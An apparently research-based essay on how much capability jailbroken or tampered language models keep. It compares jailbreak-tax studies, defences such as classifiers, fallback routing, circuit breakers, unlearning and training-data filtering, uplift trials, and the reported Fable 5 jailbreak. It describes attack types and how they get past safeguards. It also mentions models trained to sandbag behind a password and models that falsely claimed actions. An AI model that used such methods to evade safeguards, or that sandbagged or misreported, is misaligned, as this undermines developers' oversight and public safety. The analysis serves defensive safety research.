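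In research on harmless puzzles, decoding success also varies with the model and the length of the text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, decoded simple letter substitutions much better than the larger GPT-4o. Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better still, so reasoning training is not the only thing that helps. Models struggled with an encoding that made the text almost eight times as long. *CipherBank* (2025) found a significant gap between chat models and reasoning models on decryption tasks, although both had clear weaknesses. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for deliberately obscured code. Reasoning models were the most stable as the code became harder to read, and the larger ones did better.

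Decoding cannot explain the whole trend, because nine of the jailbreaks do not mainly rely on an encoding. The losses from role play and planted instructions fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% for the stronger models. Zhu and colleagues leave the cause to future work. They also cite an experiment in which models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled when they had to write their reasoning in it. A jailbreak that forces the model to work in a cipher may therefore reduce its ability somewhat, even when the model decodes the request perfectly.

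### The conflicting result from Llama models

A year earlier, Nikolić and colleagues had also asked whether the jailbreak tax is lower for more capable models, and concluded that it is not. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Without a jailbreak, accuracy rose with size, from 69.5% to 79.2% to 82.8% on biosecurity questions and from 82.1% to 93.9% to 95.1% on school arithmetic. But for most attacks, the tax was about as high on the largest model as on the smaller ones. On biosecurity questions, the attacks that most often got the largest model to answer also tended to reduce its accuracy the most.

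One possible reason is that the two studies covered different levels of ability. The strongest Llama model scored 82.8% on questions from WMDP, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the later study, scored 82.2% on the biology part of that test. If the tax only begins to fall above this level, the Llama experiment could not have detected the decline. However, two models with similar scores on a knowledge test may not be equally good at handling disguised requests. If the tax fell steadily as ability rose, some of the decline should have appeared between the smallest and largest Llama models.

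The kind of attack probably matters more. Someone can reverse an encoding exactly, but if a rewritten question has lost a number or a condition, even a perfect model cannot recover it. A simple formula, which neither team used, shows the consequence. Let *s* be the share of questions that survive the attack with their meaning intact, and *m* the share of normal accuracy the model keeps on those questions. Ignoring lucky guesses,

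jailbreak tax = 1 − (s × m)

A more capable model can increase *m* but not *s*. Encoding the questions doesn't ruin any of them, so *s* is 1 and the tax can fall to zero as models improve. If rewriting ruins 40% of the questions, *s* is 0.6, and the tax stays at 40% or more however capable the model is.

The attacks in the two studies fit this explanation. Each of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used puts the question, encoded if necessary, into a fixed template, and none needs a language model to rewrite it. The largest losses in accuracy on the Llama models came from attacks in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt. Attacks that left the question unchanged, such as a long prompt full of examples, preserved accuracy on the largest Llama model too, so a more capable model would have had little lost accuracy to recover.

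*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) also reports almost no loss of mathematical ability from a jailbreak that changes how an open model chooses its words without changing the question. This again suggests that the loss depends on how the attack changes the question, and that a model doesn't need to be exceptionally capable to keep its ability.

Nikolić and colleagues foresaw that rewriting the questions could lose information, so they told the rewriting model, GPT-4o mini, to change only the context around each question. It may not have followed this instruction reliably, but if it did, most questions kept their content and the losses must have another cause.

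Distraction is a plausible reason for a jailbroken model to perform worse. *ObfusQAte* (2025) tested models on factual questions reworded to be indirect or surrounded by misleading detail. On one set of indirect questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from 82.2% to 40.8%, and OpenAI's o3-mini lost about 49%. This suggests that rewording can halve a reasoning model's accuracy without any encoding, though the test used only 100 questions for these two models, both from early 2025. A better model might overcome distraction, but it could not restore a number missing from the prompt.

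The studies' different treatment of refusals does not explain the high Llama losses, which would have been larger if Nikolić and colleagues had counted refusals as errors, as Zhu and colleagues did. Counting refusals as errors could have exaggerated the Claude trend if the weaker models refused more jailbroken prompts. But refusals could explain the whole trend only if Haiku refused about a third of the questions and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking refused about 8%. This is unlikely, because the transcripts show Haiku failing to decode several encodings that Opus 4.5 could read.

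Better prompting explains only a small part of the gap. It made a difference of several percentage points on most jailbreaks, while the mean loss across the five tests fell by 25 points between the weakest and strongest Claude configurations. Long reasoning explains some of the rest. It cut the loss of Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond from 17.5% to 5.5%. But the mean loss fell from 33.1% to 11.4% even without maximum thinking, which reduced it further to 7.7%.

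The two results are therefore compatible if the tax shrinks for disguises that a model can undo and stays high for attacks that damage or clutter the question. This is the best available reading, but it remains a hypothesis because the results come from different models under different attacks. The Llama result is good evidence that making a model larger does not protect it against every attack. That study did not test encodings, so it is weak evidence that newer models still lose much ability under them.

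The smaller average loss of ability in more capable models matters less than it seems if an attacker can choose which jailbreak to use. Jailbreak text found by one kind of automated search barely reduced even Haiku 4.5's ability. Greater capability mainly increases the number of jailbreaks that leave a model's ability nearly intact, which helps an attacker when a developer blocks the best one.

### Does the result hold beyond Claude?

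Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models but expect the general trend to hold for other families. Models from one developer share methods and data, so the ability to read disguised text could have improved for reasons particular to Anthropic. There seems to be no full replication on another company's models, but several studies cover parts of the question.

The closest study is *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* by Huang, Li and Tang (2024). They found that in the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the stronger model scored higher on a general knowledge exam under the encoding that worked best against it. Because they included Llama 3.1, their result suggests that the type of attack, not something peculiar to Llama, explains why the two larger studies differ. But the stronger models also start from higher scores, so this does not show that they lose a smaller share of their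 performance.

More recently, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn unfamiliar ciphers from the prompt alone. The skill behind the decoding explanation is therefore not unique to Claude, but the experiment does not measure how much accuracy the models keep while using these ciphers.

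*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models based on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on six standard tests, with and without jailbreak text found by automated search. Scores stayed largely stable, apart from one science test on the Llama 2 model. This matches the near-zero losses on Claude and again shows that some attacks leave small models with most of their ability too.

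Anthropic tested its own products, but this is less of a concern than usual because the result is inconvenient for the company. It undermines the reassuring idea that a jailbroken model would be much less useful. The greater problem is that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because the researchers published short descriptions of the jailbreaks but withheld the full templates to prevent misuse.

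A more serious limit is that the test questions are harmless. A model that recognises a request for a weapon might refuse or give a deliberately weak answer, but it has little reason to do either with an ordinary science question. Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model can recognise a correct answer, while many attackers want it to produce a procedure. Wu and colleagues sampled 807 requests and answers from five jailbreak collections and classified about 40% of them as multi-step procedures. One wrong or misplaced step can ruin such an answer. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses when a model had to carry out a long task as an agent, so the small losses on exam questions may not apply to such tasks.

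### An experiment that could decide the dispute

To find out whether the jailbreak tax shrinks as models become more capable, researchers would need to run both kinds of attack on the same models. They could test weaker and stronger models from several families, including Llama and Claude, with and without long reasoning. All the models would answer the same questions under encodings, role play, automated search and rewriting.

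Every model would have to get the same rewritten prompts. In the attacks that Nikolić and colleagues used, the rewriting model adapts to the target's responses, so two targets can end up with different versions of the same question. With a fixed set, people could measure *s* directly by checking how many prompts still contain everything needed for the right answer. The researchers could also give weaker models the decoded question inside the same jailbreak. If Haiku's accuracy then recovered, it had dropped because Haiku had trouble reading the encoded question.

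Sorting the failures into refusals, misread questions and faulty reasoning would allow the team to calculate the tax under both scoring methods. The explanations predict different results:

- If lost information is the cause, the tax from encodings will fall as models improve, while the tax from rewriting will level off at the share of questions the rewriting ruined.
- If distraction is the cause, both will keep falling, because the rewritten prompts still contain the question.
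- If the Llama result holds generally, neither will fall, even among the strongest models.

This would settle the dispute for harmless questions. To find out whether the same result holds for dangerous ones, vetted specialists would have to grade how each jailbroken model and a helpful-only version of the same model answer real harmful requests. Nikolić and colleagues have asked developers to give researchers access to helpful-only versions, and suggest cybersecurity as a field where answers can be graded reliably.

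## The case that residual capability depends on the kind of defence

The first two views focus on how much an attack garbles the question and how well the model copes with that. A third view is that residual capability depends on the kind of defence. Some defences block access to an ability that the model still has, so an attacker who gets past them finds it intact. Others try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that there is less to find. If this view is right, two models that are equally hard to jailbreak could give an attacker very different amounts of help.

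The jailbreak tax doesn't capture this difference because it compares a jailbroken model only with itself. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test of dangerous biology and 76% when jailbroken, so its tax is 5%. Another model never learned the subject and scores 27% either way. Its tax is zero, even though its answers are little better than guesses.

Much of the evidence comes from *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can retrain or edit these models, which researchers call *tampering*. Tampering is a harsher test of a defence than a jailbreak, and it helps show whether the defence removed an ability or only hid it.

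### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but usually leaves its knowledge intact. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed refusals from two open-weight models in three ways: reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, an edit that suppressed an internal signal for refusal, and fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers. All three brought the models close to the top of a five-point harmfulness scale, but the abilities the models kept differed by method. The table gives scores in percent. Its last column is the share of harmful requests that got an answer that complied and passed a validity check.

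| Model | School maths | Coding | Following instructions | Valid harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 19.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 56.2 |
| Edited refusal signal | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 21.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 66.4 |
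| Edited refusal signal | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 30.9 |

Reinforcement learning and editing barely lowered scores on these tests, though reinforcement learning took about six points off the Llama model's score on a test of common sense. Fine-tuning on examples severely damaged the Llama model's general ability, and the fine-tuned model also gave far fewer valid harmful answers than the other two altered versions. The fine-tuned Qwen model lost ability too, but it gave valid harmful answers about as often as the others. A fall in general test scores is therefore a poor measure of how much less harmful help a model can give.

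The size of the damage from fine-tuning is uncertain. Kabir and Tiganj had to train the fine-tuned models for longer to make them as compliant as the others, which degraded them further, and they did not repeat the experiment with different random starts. The models altered by reinforcement learning claimed to have done things they could not do, and when asked about things that do not exist, they made up an answer at least 97% of the time. The original Qwen model did so 61% of the time and the original Llama model 16%. An attacker with such an altered model would have its full ability but less reason to trust its answers.

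*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, also found that tampering can remove refusals without much loss of capability. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Without the 90% limit, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that weakened may be of little practical use, even if a grader rates its answers as harmful.

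The same study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants. The effect went in opposite directions in two model families:

- Post-trained Qwen3 models tended to end up less harmful after tampering than their base versions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average harmfulness under malicious attacks was 0.76, against 0.84 for the base version. It refused more often, and its harmful answers were worse.
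- Instruction-tuned Llama 3 models tended to end up more harmful than their base versions, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. They refused about as often, but answered better.

Post-training teaches a model both to refuse and to give good answers, and tampering may remove the refusals without making the answers worse. These differences were small, particularly in the worst case and for the larger Llama models, so they don't establish that one developer's method is safer. But they count against any general rule that more safety training leaves a tampered model either weaker or stronger.

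A classifier also does not reduce the main model's ability, so an attacker who gets past it can use whatever ability the model keeps under the disguise, which was nearly all of it for the strongest Claude models. The classifier protects only a model that its developer hosts, because someone who obtained the model's parameters could run it without the classifier.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

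A developer can also pass a suspicious request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted. The capability therefore remains behind Fable's classifiers.

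According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology and chemistry requests currently fall back to Claude Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from either model. The weaker models have their own safeguards, which can block a request again after it falls back.

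What an attacker gets depends on which model answers. Let *p* be the chance that the stronger model gives the harmful answer, and *r* the chance that the request falls back and the weaker model gives it:

expected harm = (*p* × harm with the stronger model) + (*r* × harm with the weaker model)

Suppose that *p* is 1% and *r* is 10%, and that the harm is 100 units with the stronger model and 10 with the weaker one. Expected harm is then 1 + 1 = 2 units. Blocking flagged requests would reduce it to 1, but most of the second unit is harm an attacker could cause anyway by taking the same request straight to the weaker model. Fallback limits what an attacker gets from a request that the classifier catches, but a jailbreak that fools the classifier still reaches the full model and can still cause 100 units of harm.

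The main benefit of fallback is that legitimate users still get an answer, although a worse one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it judged that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

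Fallback also makes a model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that before Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, several independent organisations could not fully test it because it refused some test prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. A score from such a test mixes the abilities of two models and could make the stronger one look less capable than it is.

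### Making harmful answers fall apart

*Circuit breakers* act inside the model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, started from the observation that a model which gets past its own refusal can carry on to a full harmful answer. They tried to make the internal states behind such answers unusable, whatever prompt had led to them. An internal state is the list of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Their training method compares the states of the original model with those of the new one, and minimises two quantities:

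on harmful text: max(0, cos(original state, new state))

on harmless text: the distance between the original state and the new state

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training on the first quantity therefore pushes the model's states on harmful text away from those that produced a harmful answer, while training on the second keeps everything else as it was. Training begins with all the weight on the first quantity and ends with equal weight on both. When the training works, a model that starts a harmful answer stops or produces nonsense.

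In the original tests of circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack, while the model's score for conversation quality barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to one of those attacks. That attack alters the numbers into which a model converts its prompt, so it requires access to the model's internals and can't be used by someone who can only type prompts. Hossain and colleagues later included a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers among their 21 models, and tampering made it highly harmful too.

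Unlike most defences, circuit breakers can still spoil a model's answer when they partly fail. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on a model that researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and then fitted with circuit breakers. One way of recovering the ability seemed to restore 89% of it on multiple-choice questions, but these missed most of the remaining protection. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

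The protection is not permanent, however. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models protected by circuit breakers and fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological weapons, and the defence quickly stopped working. The text contained none of the hidden knowledge, so the models must have had it all along. Circuit breakers therefore block access to knowledge from inside the model, although a partly broken circuit breaker can look as if it has removed that knowledge.

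### Unlearning

*Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. A common one, RMU, trains the model until its internal states on the unwanted subject resemble random noise, while preserving its states on other text. To test whether the knowledge is gone, researchers fine-tune the model on the subject and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. If the knowledge was only suppressed, the model should need far less text to recover it than a model that never learned the subject would need to learn it.

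In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made this comparison using medicine as a harmless stand-in, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They applied RMU to some models and trained others on text with the medical content removed. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as much medical fine-tuning text to recover its medical ability as a model trained with the most thorough filtering. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text, so a developer who tested the models only at that stage would have picked the weaker defence.

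The most common objection to removing knowledge as a defence is that unlearned knowledge is easy to recover. This is a good objection to current unlearning methods, which seem to leave much of the knowledge in place, but it applies less to knowledge the model never acquired.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strict filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of keywords, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A more selective version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

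The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but did no better than chance on biothreat questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. One attack on the models' internal states raised their multiple-choice scores, but it failed when the models could not compare the options, so it may have improved their guessing more than their knowledge.

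The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get. The biology texts they used are only a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge, yet they come from a set of test materials that cost more than $200,000 to produce. A state programme could afford this, but the cost might stop a lone attacker.

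Rathi and Radford refined the method by removing individual words and phrases from the training data, since a mostly harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The word-level models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

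The latest step is to make the model actively worse at the subject while it learns everything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. They measured how much medical text it took to bring each model of about 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one:

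| Defence | Medical text needed (millions of tokens) | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The relative gain is large, and it grew from a factor of 3 at the smallest size tested, but the absolute amount is still tiny. At roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the text the model had already been trained on.

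That figure is hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Part of the difference is probably due to what each paper measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which can improve quickly as the model picks up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the largest suppressed model was still worse on medical questions than the model with filtered documents at the end of a longer attack, well after it had caught up on medical articles. The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore fluent text may therefore be a poor guide to the amount needed to restore usable knowledge, which matters more to an attacker.

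### Supplying the missing facts

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, chosen to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, because the model could no longer use the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

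The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a person with the abstract could easily have answered these questions without the model. The model would add more by working out which passages matter and combining facts from many of them, which this test did not measure. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without background knowledge would also have to reason at length about the subject, giving a classifier more text to flag, though this helps only when the developer hosts the model.

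O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could keep sensitive facts in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. Someone who jailbroke the public model would then get less from it, and approved researchers would lose little.

### The cost to legitimate users

Removing knowledge from a model takes it away from everyone, including people who need it to make vaccines or treat patients. In Rathi and Radford's tests, word-level filtering of medical content slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and did not visibly lower them in more distant subjects. Harmful and useful knowledge are harder to separate in real dual-use subjects, because the same fact can help make a treatment or a weapon. The filtered models were also poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily make them refuse questions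 about one branch and answer questions about another.

Filters also misclassify some text. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists high costs, labelling errors and the many languages of the web among the reasons filtering is difficult. Developers have to trade off letting dangerous text through against discarding harmless text.

One answer is to offer two models, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for vetted users. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. They conclude that a developer could add the filtered material back later without retraining from scratch, though this would still be expensive for an attacker.

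Blocking also has drawbacks, as biologists who tried to use Fable 5 found, but a developer can correct mistakes in blocking more easily than mistakes in filtering training data. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it within weeks, without changing the main model. To restore material it has wrongly filtered out, a developer has to train the model itself further.

### Facts and skills

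Filtering training data works when the dangerous part of an ability consists of facts found in a small share of documents, but it does not seem to work for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that a model can be abusive, or try to help with a harmful request, without needing precise knowledge that a filter could remove.

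Reasoning is harder still to remove, because a model can learn it from almost anything it reads. No set of documents teaches a model to plan an experiment for a weapon but not for a medicine. The problem is plainer in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Removing that skill would make the model much less useful to programmers, so a developer has to rely mainly on blocking.

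A defender of filtering can reply that a model needs knowledge to reason from. A capable model that lacks the details of a laboratory procedure might produce a plausible plan that fails in practice, so filtering could give real protection against novices in biology. But a strong enough model might work out the missing details from related knowledge, or learn them from the few documents that slipped through the filter. Rathi and Radford raise the second possibility, and warn that filtering could become less effective again at much larger scales.

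The published experiments are too small to settle this. The 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data answered only about half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 82.2% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Some leading developers have mentioned filtering dangerous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed or how it had checked the result. A developer who wants credit for removing an ability would have to show that the model still lacks it after experts have fine-tuned the model, given it reference material and let it reason at length.

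## The case that harm depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere

A jailbroken model can keep nearly all of its ability and still give an attacker nothing new. If a search engine or a poorly guarded rival would have given the same help, the jailbreak has saved the attacker some trouble and little else. On this fourth view, the harm from a jailbreak depends on its uplift, measured against the best alternative within the attacker's reach:

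gain from a jailbreak = performance with the jailbroken model − performance with the best alternative

If a jailbroken model helps an attacker less than their best alternative would, the added harm counts as zero, because the attacker would use the alternative. Some attackers have only the internet, while others have an older model or a laboratory full of experts. Much of the disagreement about this view is over which of these alternatives to compare the model with.

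### From lost ability to lost gain

The jailbreak tax interacts with what the attacker could get elsewhere, as figures in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) show. In a trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (± 11), and people with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13). The Opus 4 score was about 2.5 times the internet score, a little under the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stricter protections. Everyone who used Opus 4 still made critical errors.

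Full access to Opus 4 adds 38 points for someone who otherwise has only the internet, but only 21 for someone who can already use Sonnet 4 freely. The second case is realistic because Anthropic does not put its weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4, and publicly known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most models that lack such classifiers.

A jailbreak tax lowers the 63% but leaves the alternative where it was. It therefore removes a larger share of the gain than of the score:

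share of the gain lost = (jailbreak tax × normal score) / (normal score − alternative score)

The table applies this formula to the trial's scores.

| Jailbreak tax on Opus 4 | Gain lost if the alternative is the internet | Gain lost if the alternative is Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% | 30% |
| 20% | 33% | 60% |
| 40% | 66% | 100% |

If a jailbreak reduced Opus 4's performance by a third, an attacker who has Sonnet 4 would have no reason to use it, while an attacker with only the internet would keep almost half of the gain from using Opus 4. If the reduction were 2%, about what Zhu and colleagues measured for the best attack on a stronger model, both attackers would keep nearly all of their gain.

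These calculations are rough because the trial's margins of error overlap, rubric points don't directly measure harm, and jailbreaking Sonnet 4 would also reduce its abilities somewhat. But they show why a moderate loss of ability from jailbreaking can matter a great deal when the attacker has a close substitute, and much less when there is none.

### A trial with a working jailbreak

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stricter protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why it considered the protections sufficient. The report defines harm as the harm that advanced AI adds compared with a world in which attackers had only the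 tools of 2023.

Anthropic assumed that such attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worried most about what it calls *highly effective universal jailbreaks*, which also keep the answers specific, detailed and correct. Anthropic wrote in a companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that jailbreaks which substantially reduce a model's capabilities "are unlikely to uplift a threat actor".

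Loss of capability was a secondary part of the argument. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and counted some loss of capability as a further reduction in risk. It also relied on that loss, with less confidence, in case a short exchange was enough to help an attacker. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report from the company, thinks a short exchange could plausibly be enough. An attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps, so a single good answer could make a substantial difference.

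Some of the evidence came from a public challenge in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Passing answers contained fewer of the expected details than a helpful-only model's answers, averaging 4.8 points against 7.0 over the eight questions, or about 31% less. This is weak evidence of lost capability, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because participants moved on once they had a passing answer. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the helpful-only model's.

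A small trial tested uplift directly. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. It divided them into three groups of eight:

- The control group had only internet search tools.
- The helpful-only group had a model without safeguards.
- The safeguarded group had a protected model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert.

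The first two groups worked over two days. Anthropic gave the safeguarded group a third day because of technical problems at the start, and staff checked that the tool could get virology answers out of the model. People with extensive biosecurity experience then graded the plans against a rubric written in advance.

The helpful-only group did significantly better than the safeguarded and control groups, whose results did not differ significantly from each other. So for these novices, a jailbreak that worked in the ordinary sense gave no detectable advantage over a search engine.

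With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage over the internet. The gap between the jailbroken and unrestricted models is more convincing because it showed up even in groups this small. The extra day should have narrowed the gap, although the technical problems may have widened it. Some of the gap may reflect the nuisance of working through a tool rather than worse answers. That nuisance would still protect the public from a novice, but a more patient or skilled attacker might overcome it. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do as much damage.

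### The argument nine months later

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic again focused on highly effective universal jailbreaks. It had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak of its ASL-3 classifiers since May 2025. Its contractors had found none in private forums either, though they may not have had access to the right ones. An average of more than 100 people a month were looking for jailbreaks for rewards of up to $45,000.

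Those people and other testers found some jailbreaks. Most seemed to make the model perform worse, "sometimes substantially", but Anthropic describes its testing of this as limited. Fixing the jailbreaks also took longer than Anthropic had hoped. In 2025 it had said it could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. Delays matter under Anthropic's assumptions because an attacker who needs weeks of help can get it only if a jailbreak keeps working that long.

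The company relies on the fourth view alone for its weaker models, such as Sonnet 4. It gives them lighter protections because it believes they would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them.

The attacker's best alternative can also be the same model without its classifiers. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from them, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, so an attacker who stole such access would not need a jailbreak. Anthropic also disclosed in its August risk report that contractors had used its models for eleven months without the bioweapons classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

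### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak took one of the most capable models off the market, and the dispute turned on whether weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account:

- On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners.
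- Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.
- On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
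- Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 were among those that could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.
- On June 30, the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

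If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from those particular answers. Anthropic also says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5. It says the technique worked only on requests within a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution.

The comparison is persuasive about the answers in Amazon's report but less so about the technique. Reproducing a known result is easier than finding it, particularly if someone tells the model where to look, and Anthropic does not say how much help it gave the weaker models. The old results also don't show what the same prompting would have produced on harder software. Someone would have to test the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in getting its model back on sale, but it worked with the government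 and Amazon on the review, which makes a serious error less likely.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Users bear this inconvenience to close a bypass that, by the company's own account, had given attackers nothing they didn't already have.

Anthropic sometimes defines a jailbreak partly by what the attacker gains from it. In response to a separate claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to provide meaningful help with high-risk activities such as developing bioweapons. This is a sensible test of what deserves an urgent response, but it makes a claim that nobody has found a jailbreak less informative, because a technique can get past safeguards without counting as one.

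### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

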